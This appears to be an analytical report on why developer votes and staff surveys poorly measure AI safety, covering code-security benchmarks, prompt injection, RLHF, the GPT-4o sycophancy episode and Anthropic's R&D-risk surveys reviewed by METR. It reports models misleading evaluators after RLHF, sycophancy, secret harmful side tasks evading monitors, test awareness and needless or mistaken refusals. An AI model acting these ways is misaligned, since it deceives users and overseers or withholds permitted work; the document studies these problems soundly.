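Other benchmarks found the same gap with different tasks. *BaxBench* (2025) had models write the server side of web applications. The best model, OpenAI's o1, produced correct programs 62% of the time, and on average the researchers successfully attacked around half of the correct programs each model wrote. In *SecureAgentBench* (2025), which used tasks from projects with known vulnerabilities, the best combination of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure only 15.2% of the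 time.

All of these figures are for models that companies have since replaced, some of them several times, and current models may write much safer code. Developers' votes would probably not show this improvement, because it is still just as hard to spot a vulnerability by using a program.

None of the preference studies described so far tested the code for security, so they provide no direct evidence of whether developers would choose the more secure of two programs. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on how people judge code they have written with help. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Participants who trusted the assistant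 less and put more work into their prompts wrote code with fewer vulnerabilities.

*Lost at C* (2023), a study of 58 student programmers, found a much smaller effect. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than students without one. The two studies used different tasks, and both used very old assistants, so they don't settle whether AI makes code less secure. The finding about confidence is more relevant here, because if people can feel surer about less secure code, they may vote for the program that seems safer over the one that is.

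Researchers could test this with the thousands of votes between pairs of websites that Code Arena's organisers have released. They could run the same security tests on both websites in each pair and, where only one was vulnerable, count how often voters chose the safer one. A result near 50% would mean that the votes contain no information about security. A result below 50% would be worse, since it would mean that something voters like, such as extra features, tends to introduce vulnerabilities.

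Some problems with maintainability appear only later, but people who read the code can judge some of it right away, as Anthropic's testers and METR's maintainers did. Someone who only tries out a finished website can't make that judgment because they don't see the code.

A survey could make security more visible in the same way, by running a vulnerability scanner on both programs and showing voters the results. In the formula, d would rise from near zero to the share of flaws the scanner finds. The vote would then depend on how much developers care about security, as well as on whether they can recognise it.

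### Two mid-tier models with different risks

Sonnet 5 came close to Opus 4.8 on much ordinary work, so a developer with routine tasks might have had little reason to pay for Opus. But the two models differed greatly in their ability to do harm. Anthropic tested whether its models could exploit known vulnerabilities in Firefox 147. Sonnet 5 never produced a working exploit and achieved partial control in 13.2% of attempts, The Decoder reported. Opus 4.8 did far better. Axios described Sonnet 5 as a way to get more capable agents without the cyber risks of Anthropic's most powerful systems.

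Anthropic's automated behavioural audit puts a model through many simulated situations and scores misaligned behaviour, meaning deception, help with misuse and other conduct Anthropic doesn't want. Sonnet 5's rate of misaligned behaviour was lower than Sonnet 4.6's but somewhat higher than Opus 4.8's. A developer's preference between Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 wouldn't show that Sonnet 5, the cheaper model, was less able to attack a browser or that it was slightly more inclined to misbehave.

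Even dangerous abilities don't rise and fall together. In its system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged the model's abilities relevant to biological weapons to be broadly comparable to those of Opus 4.8. It rated the risk from the model's misalignment as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models, although the model's conduct had improved on most measures. This can happen because a more capable model could do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

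By September, Anthropic judged the cyber abilities of its mid-tier model, Sonnet 5.5, to be comparable to those of Opus 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* described Opus 5 as nearly as good as the company's most capable model at finding vulnerabilities, but well behind it at exploiting them. Sonnet 5.5 was the first Sonnet to launch with cyber safeguards like those of Anthropic's most capable models. Higher-risk requests are answered by Sonnet 5 instead, and Constantin reports that the user can see this happen.

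Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 were both sold as cheaper models that came close to the current Opus on everyday work, but one needed fairly light cyber safeguards and the other needed much stricter ones. Similar appeal to developers is therefore weak evidence of similar risk. Anthropic didn't publish preference rates for either model, so this comparison of their appeal relies on their performance and testers' comments. Preference rates wouldn't have shown how well either model writes exploits unless the voters had been trying to write them.

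Nor does a more dangerous model necessarily behave worse. Opus 5 had the best results of any Claude model up to that time on the behavioural audit, according to Anthropic, beating Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on a variety of measures. Among the newest models, the scores are mixed:

| Measure | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful coding requests refused | 85.2% | 81.0% |
| Harmful computer-use tasks refused | 79.5% | 79.5% |
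| Misleading behaviours in simulated sessions | Worse on most | Better on most |
| Sticking to its beliefs under pressure (MASK) | Better | Worse |
| Secretly completing a harmful side task when a monitor can't read its reasoning | Less often | More often |

Someone choosing a model for an unsupervised job would want to know all of this, and would have to weigh the rows according to the job.

Developer preference and danger may be connected to some extent over longer periods, because general ability helps with both ordinary programming and hacking. Anthropic attributes Sonnet 5's slightly higher rate of partial exploits to general improvement rather than specific training. A model that developers strongly prefer to one from two years earlier will probably also be more dangerous. But the connection is too loose to help decide whether to release a particular model, because the harm a model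 can do also depends on what the company trained it on and what its safeguards block.

### What a satisfied user can't report

Misuse is a difficult case for preference surveys because a criminal who asks for malware and gets it will be satisfied. In one small investigation, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6 would complete simple spreadsheet tasks that clearly served cybercrime, organ theft or human trafficking when it worked through a graphical interface, though it refused them in other settings. In the same investigation, it refused to open a company's password-protected personnel files even though the user had asked it to and supplied the password. Only the mistaken refusal would upset an honest customer.

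Safeguards are unattractive in any preference survey because users notice when they are wrongly refused but don't see the attacks that were prevented. In Claude Code, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber-related requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused more legitimate ones. If honest users outnumber attackers by thousands to one, their votes could easily favour the model that helps attackers more.

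Improvements in resistance to attack can be just as hard to see. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions for the model to follow in something it reads, such as a web page. Anthropic tested two generations of its smallest model against an automated attacker that had been refined against earlier Claude models. In coding tasks, 58% of the attacks succeeded against Haiku 4.5, compared with fewer than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5. This may be one of the most important differences between the two models for an agent that reads outside material, but a developer whose agent was never attacked would not have noticed it.

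A survey of a few hundred people won't find rare misconduct because it covers too few sessions. The number of sessions needed for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once is about three divided by its frequency. For misconduct that occurs in one session out of 10,000, that is 30,000 sessions, and someone would also have to recognise it. A popular model might have 30,000 sessions every few minutes.

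The behavioural audit is meant to get around this by creating situations in which misconduct is more likely. The audit of Sonnet 5.5 covered about 1,850 scenarios, according to Help Net Security, and found no evidence that the model pursued goals that conflicted with users' intentions. Anthropic acknowledges that its tests can't detect every failure. One reason for doubt is that models may recognise a test. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by the model's internal activity, although this had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

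Tests can also be too easy to show differences between models. In February, Anthropic said that Sonnet 4.6, much like Opus 4.6, scored close to the maximum on its existing cyber tests. Four months later, Sonnet 4.6 produced no working exploits on the Firefox test. Someone who read only the February scores could have overestimated its abilities.

The most widely used model doesn't always get the closest inspection. Sonnet 4.6 became the default on Anthropic's free and basic paid plans, but Anthropic gave it a somewhat lighter alignment assessment than Opus 4.6 because it was less capable and had similar training. Anthropic also couldn't arrange an in-depth assessment by outside experts, because either Anthropic or the experts preferred to spend the time on models that advanced the frontier. Focusing on those models is a sensible way to look for the most extreme dangers, but for a rare fault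 that does a little harm each time, the number of users matters more than whether the model is the company's best.

### When approval becomes the target

Measures of preference can miss qualities that matter for safety. Companies also use preferences to train models, and this training can make those qualities worse.

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. The company then adjusts the original model so that its answers get higher predicted approval. The reward model can't learn to penalise faults that evaluators can't see, so training can teach the original model to hide a fault when that is easier than fixing it.

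Suppose a model has failed at a task. People approve of 30% of its answers when it admits this. When it falsely claims success, they approve 90% of the time if they believe the claim and 5% of the time if they catch it. If they catch a share d of false claims, the average approval for lying is

0.90(1 − d) + 0.05d

This is above 30% whenever d is less than about 0.71. In this example, training rewards false claims until people catch about 71% of them. If people caught half, most of the evaluators would sincerely say that they hate being lied to, but training would still produce a model that lies.

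In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People had between three and ten minutes to judge whether an answer was right. After training, people approved of the models' work more often, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

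If a model gets half of its programs wrong both before and after such training, an 18-point rise means people will approve about nine more programs per hundred. A company that tracked approval would record an improvement even though the model was still getting half of its programs wrong.

The researchers hadn't tried to make the models deceptive. In the reading task, the models learned to defend wrong answers with invented or carefully selected evidence. In programming, they learned to write partly wrong code that still passed the tests people wrote for it. This code was also harder to read and had fewer of the common errors that people look for. The models were small by today's standards, and the evaluators were in a hurry. But most people who vote on AI-written code are also in a hurry, with the typical Code Arena vote coming after about three minutes.

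### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. On April 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

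OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the evidence the company had before the launch. The new version did well on automatic tests, and the small share of users who were given it in trials seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought that its behaviour felt slightly wrong. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had to weigh the experts' impressions against the favourable results. It launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

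The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that such ratings can favour more agreeable answers, and that the changes as a whole had probably weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also made other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the ratings may not have been the only cause.

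Users can see a model's praise, but they are badly placed to judge whether they deserve it, which makes sycophancy hard for them to recognize. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone.

The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a preference survey, these participants would have favoured the model that gave them worse advice.

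A developer who asks a model whether a database plan is sound gets an answer before there is any program to run, so a vote cast at that moment has the same weakness as the ratings in the experiments. The developer will at least find out eventually if the plan is bad, whereas someone wrongly told that they were right to fall out with their brother may never find out. Companies face the same temptation in both cases, since a model that people want to use again is good for business. The worry is not only hypothetical, given the earlier evidence that companies can train models to win arena votes.

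One way to keep a measurement informative is to keep it out of training. Anthropic uses people's preferences to improve its models, and pays workers to choose between answers, among other tasks. It says that its behavioural audits inform its general decisions about training, but that it doesn't train on the audit scenarios or build training tasks to raise the audit scores. If it did, a good audit result would be harder to interpret, as approval ratings are after a company has trained a model to raise them.

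### Developers do ask for honesty

However, developers are not asking for flattery. Anthropic's testers gave honesty and restraint among their reasons for choosing Sonnet 4.6. Help Net Security quoted David Loker of CodeRabbit, which reviews code with AI, praising Sonnet 5.5 for better judgement and for no longer searching the web too often. Although the seller chose these endorsements, it would have picked ones it expected to appeal to buyers.

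The GPT-4o episode also supports the reply. Users hated the update once enough of them had used it for a few days and compared their experiences, and OpenAI withdrew it because of their complaints. Their considered judgement corrected their misleading first ratings. Complaints from Claude Code users similarly exposed faults that internal tests had missed.

False claims are often easier to catch in programming than in most other uses of AI. If a model falsely reports that all the tests pass, the developer will usually find out within minutes. In the earlier example's terms, d may well be above 0.71 for claims like this, in which case training on approval pushes a model towards honesty. The cheating rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.5 are at least consistent with preference and honesty improving together.

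How far this goes depends on whether people like honesty when it is inconvenient. Sonnet 4.6 sometimes lectured users about dangerous or unwise requests, where other models mentioned the concern and then did the task. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more prone to what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are needlessly discouraging or moralising. Users have good reason to vote against a lecture. But a company that trains away everything users find discouraging may lose some useful warnings, and it can't tell from the votes where to stop.

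Organisers can design a survey so that votes better reflect a model's honesty. They could wait to collect a vote until the tests have run, or ask again a month later, when the developer has had to change the code. They could show voters the model's claims next to the results of checking them. They could also ask about particular faults, because answers to "Did it tell you anything that turned out to be false?" are easier to interpret than a vote that mixes honesty with speed and style. Each of these steps helps people notice a larger share of the faults, which makes both the survey and any training based on it more reliable.

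They would make it possible to measure most of the visible qualities and some of the delayed ones. They would reveal very little about misuse, because the person who knows that a model has helped with an attack is usually the attacker. A company has to look for misuse itself and be willing to keep a safeguard that makes its model slightly less popular.

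## Staff surveys as evidence about dangerous capability

A company has to judge whether a model has dangerous abilities before many people have used it. Anthropic watches for the ability to carry out AI research, because a model that could do this without help might speed up AI development so much that the company's methods of testing and controlling its models couldn't keep pace. To judge how close its models were to this point, Anthropic came to rely on its own staff's impressions, as it had relied on testers' impressions when it advertised Sonnet 4.6.

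### When the tests stopped working

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards, included a threshold called AI R&D-4. A model would cross it if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them to an acceptable level.

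For earlier models, Anthropic could use rule-out tests to determine whether a model had crossed the threshold. Any model able to replace a researcher should be able to do the tasks in these tests, so a model that fails them can't have crossed it. Passing them proves much less, because the tasks are short and well defined, unlike a researcher's job.

By November 2025, the tests had almost stopped being useful. In its system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model's best attempt made one piece of low-level code run 252 times faster, against a threshold of 100. On a second set of research tasks, the model scored 0.604, when only a score below 0.6 would have ruled out dangerous capability. It still failed a few tests, including writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, which Anthropic estimated would take a person about 40 hours.

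### Asking 18 heavy users

Anthropic therefore added a survey of 18 technical staff, mostly from the 30 people in the company who used Claude Code the most. They spent more than two hours trying Opus 4.5 on their own research and engineering tasks, and kept notes and transcripts. Then they estimated how much the model raised their productivity, and Anthropic asked them directly whether it could completely automate the job of a junior researcher.

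None of the 18 staff surveyed believed that Opus 4.5 had crossed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. Respondents reported a median productivity gain of 100%, or twice as much work done, and a mean gain of 220%.

Under Anthropic's rule, the survey would help rule out the capability if fewer than half of the participants thought Opus 4.5 could replace a junior researcher and the median productivity estimate was below three times normal. Eight of the 18 participants could therefore have said that the model could do a junior researcher's whole job, and the result would still have counted as evidence that it couldn't. The mean estimate works out at 3.2 times normal, so the result would have been over the limit if the rule had used the mean instead of the median. Anthropic described the survey as new and said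 that its thresholds would probably change.

A critic whom wunan quoted on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, thought the system card contained very little evidence against an imminent and dramatic acceleration of AI research, and suspected that the staff had overestimated their productivity gains. A reader who finds the survey reassuring has to trust what the staff said about replacing a junior colleague while doubting what they said about their own productivity.

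### Sixteen staff and five second answers

Anthropic's judgement about Opus 4.5 was "also informed" by the survey. When it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that the judgement was "primarily informed" by staff impressions and a new survey of 16 people. According to the system card, none of the 16 believed the model could fully automate an entry-level remote research or engineering job, even with the supporting software likely to be available soon.

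SmarterX, a company that reports on AI in business, adds that the 16 put their productivity gains at between 30% and 700%, with a mean of 152%. That is lower than the mean for Opus 4.5, which was the weaker model on most of Anthropic's tests. With so few respondents, one or two answers can change the mean substantially. Without one respondent who reported 700%, it drops to about 115%.

The system card's "none" also differed from the staff's first answers. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes how Anthropic arrived at it. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months with modest improvements to its scaffolding (the harness and other software around it). Eleven people chose the least alarming answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)",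 and five did not.

Anthropic then messaged those five directly. Four eventually agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered the question directly, but Anthropic counted this person as a no and told METR that the respondent had clearly been answering a different question.

Anthropic said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It expected such assessments to become "substantially more ambiguous in the future". The explanation is plausible, because the question combines a job, a deadline and an amount of extra engineering, and people could easily disagree about any of the three. Some respondents thought Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher with powerful enough scaffolding, and in one of Anthropic's tests an experimental scaffold had more than doubled the model's performance.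 The answers therefore depended heavily on how respondents interpreted the word "modest", which Anthropic left out when it summarised the survey in its February Risk Report.

But Anthropic checked only the answers that implied a higher risk. If some people had misread the question as easier than it was and others as harder, messaging only those who gave alarming answers would correct only the first group's mistakes. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

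### What zero out of 16 can rule out

Even if we accept the final answers, 16 people are too few to show that hardly anyone at Anthropic disagreed. Suppose that the 16 were a random sample of the technical staff, and that a share q of all the staff believed that Opus 4.6 met the threshold. The chance that nobody in the sample held this belief is

(1 − q)¹⁶

This falls to 5% when q is about 17%. Zero out of 16 is therefore compatible with as many as one in six of the staff holding the view, using a one-sided 95% bound. The bound rises if we count the disputed answers differently:

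| How to count the answers | Respondents above "unlikely" | Upper bound for all staff |
|---|---|---|
| As Anthropic reported them | 0 of 16 | 17% |
| Leaving out the person who never answered directly | 0 of 15 | 18% |
| Counting that person as a yes | 1 of 16 | 26% |
| Using everyone's first answer | 5 of 16 | 55% |

Anthropic would need about 300 randomly chosen people, all answering no, to bring the bound down to 1%.

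The 18 who tested Opus 4.5 were not a random sample. Heavy users may be unusually impressed by AI or unusually familiar with its faults, so they could overestimate or underestimate the model. Colleagues also talk to one another, so they may share a mistake that asking more of them wouldn't correct. The share of staff who believe something is also not the probability that it is true, since all of Anthropic's staff could have said no and been wrong.

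### METR's objections

Anthropic used the result of a survey of 16 staff members to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR reviewed the argument with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material, and it considered the small sample only a minor issue. It was more concerned that the lowest answer option, "unlikely", covered every probability from 0% to 50%. If all 16 respondents had thought there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, they would all have chosen "unlikely", and Anthropic could have published the same result.

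METR also doubted that the respondents were well calibrated. People are well calibrated if things they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. In METR's 2025 trial, developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR was especially sceptical that people who hadn't used a model for long could estimate what it could do with the best possible setup.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Staff could see from its title and first line that Anthropic would use it to decide whether Opus 4.6 needed the next level of safeguards. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated this another minor issue, since it isn't wrong to tell people what a survey is for.

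A more basic objection was that Anthropic had asked about full automation, but AI could become dangerous before then. If models did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction of the research, progress might speed up enormously without any researcher becoming replaceable. Staff could then correctly answer no even if the danger the question was meant to detect was already present.

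METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating any important field of research. In its summary of the original review, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the Risk Report. The evidence from public use existed only because Anthropic had already released the model, so it couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to release it.

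Anthropic had also taken a precaution that made the survey less important. In November 2025, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10. If the staff were wrong about the threshold, Anthropic had already done much of the extra safety analysis that crossing it would have required. But its February Risk Report still relied mainly on the survey to claim that automated research posed very little risk.

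METR recommended several changes:

- let people answer with any percentage, or add an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)"
- survey more people, and report how long they had used the model and what kind of access they had
- use neutral wording
- track other signs of faster progress, such as spending on AI research and how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power

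Anthropic paid more attention to the pace of progress in its later publications. According to thezvi, it estimated in the Opus 5.5 system card that its research was moving at least 1.5 times as fast as before, and raised the estimate to about 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card. There is less evidence that the staff surveys became more rigorous, since the best-known results from later in 2026 come from informal Slack polls.

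### From twice as productive to 12 times

The productivity estimates have risen quickly. The table converts them all to multiples of what people thought they would achieve without AI.

| Model | Who answered | Self-reported productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | median 2 times, mean 3.2 times |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | mean 2.5 times |
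| Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Anthropic staff | median 4 times |
| Mythos 5, a few months before October 2026 | Anthropic staff | about 6 times |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | Anthropic staff, in informal polls | about 12 times |

The last two figures come from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The rows aren't strictly comparable because the questions and respondents varied. By contrast, the technical workers in METR's survey thought AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

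Anthropic didn't take the answers at face value. In April, the system card for Mythos Preview included the fourfold productivity estimate but said AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a critique by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, asked Anthropic to state more precisely how much it thought AI was speeding up its staff. The group argued that, ideally, an outside organisation would question employees and managers. It added that Anthropic could reasonably leave such surveys out of system cards if it didn't think they revealed much.

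On November 5, 2026, the outside organisation METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and about 15 interviews with key staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person doesn't necessarily make the company faster.

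METR put more weight on benchmark results. Anthropic keeps an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, so it can track progress for longer than any one test would allow. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

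Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

The index behind this estimate doesn't depend on how productive anyone feels, but the estimate has other problems. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other kinds of work, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could have helped competitors. Readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they would with a fully published study.

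The finding is also relevant to METR's objection to the February survey. Staff told METR that the acceleration came mostly from AI assisting researchers, not from models working alone. Anthropic's pace could therefore double while its researchers kept their jobs, and a survey about replacing them wouldn't have shown the change. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the separate "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

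Anthropic's own warnings had been milder. In its August Risk Report, the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reported that the company was seeing signs of acceleration. METR also reviewed the Risk Report and concluded that it "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

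### One person's speed and a company's pace

Staff reports of feeling 12 times as productive may be consistent with a company moving 1.9 times as fast. Kwa, a METR researcher, has worked out how the two figures might relate, though not all of Kwa's colleagues share these conclusions.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, however. A common formula in economics, the Cobb–Douglas production function, treats a researcher's output as

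output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time the researcher spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and AI doesn't help with anything else, then eight times as much code raises the researcher's output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The true figure could be lower. AI may use more lines of code than a person would to do the same thing, and people use it to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. For example, Kwa mentions that people at METR redid a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive.

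The company's pace also depends on computing power, because researchers need chips to run their experiments and may have to wait for results no matter how fast they write code. Kwa uses a formula suggested by another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt:

pace = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is how much faster the researchers work and C is the increase in computing power. To find the effect of AI assistance alone, set C to 1. Researchers who are 2.8 times as productive then make the company 1.8 times as fast.

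If the staff were really 12 times as productive, the company would be 3.9 times as fast, well above METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the formula is roughly right, a shortage of computing power therefore explains only part of the gap. The staff probably also overestimated their gains or counted work that did little for the company's models. A pace of 1.9 would mean that researchers are about 3.2 times as productive, even if AI assistance caused all of the acceleration.

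The formula raises a similar doubt about the earlier survey. If Mythos Preview had made staff four times as productive, Anthropic's pace would have slightly more than doubled. The company thought its pace had increased by much less, so it must have either discounted its employees' answers or used a different method to relate them to its pace.

### What happens when the impressions are wrong

When Anthropic used testers' preferences to advertise Sonnet 4.6, the likely error was to overstate AI progress. A customer who believed the figure might have chosen the wrong model, but could switch back the next week. In a safety case, staff impressions can instead understate progress. The company may then go without safeguards it needs, and perhaps nobody will notice until the model has done harm.

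METR's 2025 trial found that developers overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's employees share this bias and still say in staff surveys that a model can't replace a junior researcher, the bias is a reason to trust their answer more.

Judging how much time a model saves today is different from predicting what it could do in three months with better software. Everyday use mostly shows how a model typically performs with the tools people have, but the safety question is about the most it could do. To account for this, Anthropic runs its automated tests for dangerous capabilities on several versions of a model and counts the highest score, because one success is enough to show that the model can do the task.

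The most important answers in the Opus 4.6 survey were the five unusual ones. Although a majority vote is a reasonable way to choose an office tool, it is a poor way to find out whether something is possible, because one employee who has discovered how to make a model do a researcher's job knows more about that than 15 who haven't. The five may have misunderstood the question, as Anthropic says, but reaching agreement with them in a conversation doesn't test whether they were right.

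### What staff can see

Anthropic had a good reason to survey its staff. A junior researcher has to pursue a vague goal for weeks, notice when the plan is failing, and work with other people, and the automated tests covered none of these skills. Anthropic argued that building realistic tests of them might cost more than studying how its employees used the model, and work less well.

The employees also gave reasons for their answers. They found that Opus 4.5 did very well on clearly specified tasks but didn't understand the wider goal as a human colleague would. Staff who tried Opus 4.6 said it could work by itself for days but couldn't manage a task lasting a week. Epoch AI's graders later found a similar weakness in newer models. Specific complaints like these are more useful than a count of yes and no answers, because someone can check whether the next model still has the fault.

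Anthropic asked its 18 testers for a little over two hours of deliberate evaluation, then used their views to help decide whether the model could stay on course for several weeks. That was little time for such a judgement. The testers' long experience with earlier models would have helped, but they couldn't learn from it how much the new one had improved at long tasks.

For biological risks, Anthropic used people's expertise but relied less on their impressions. In one trial of Opus 4.6, it divided 20 molecular biologists into two groups, one with the model and one with only the internet, and had independent experts grade their plans. Those with the model scored about twice as high, but the graders didn't consider any plan both highly creative and likely to work. A similar trial for AI research would be slow and expensive, and when METR recently attempted one, it had trouble finding people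 willing to work without AI.

Anthropic could test whether a model can replace a researcher without asking anyone to give up AI. If an employee thinks a model could do an entry-level researcher's job with better scaffolding, Anthropic could let that employee build the scaffolding and then give the model a month of an entry-level researcher's assignments. Reviewers could then grade the work without knowing whether a person or the model had done it.
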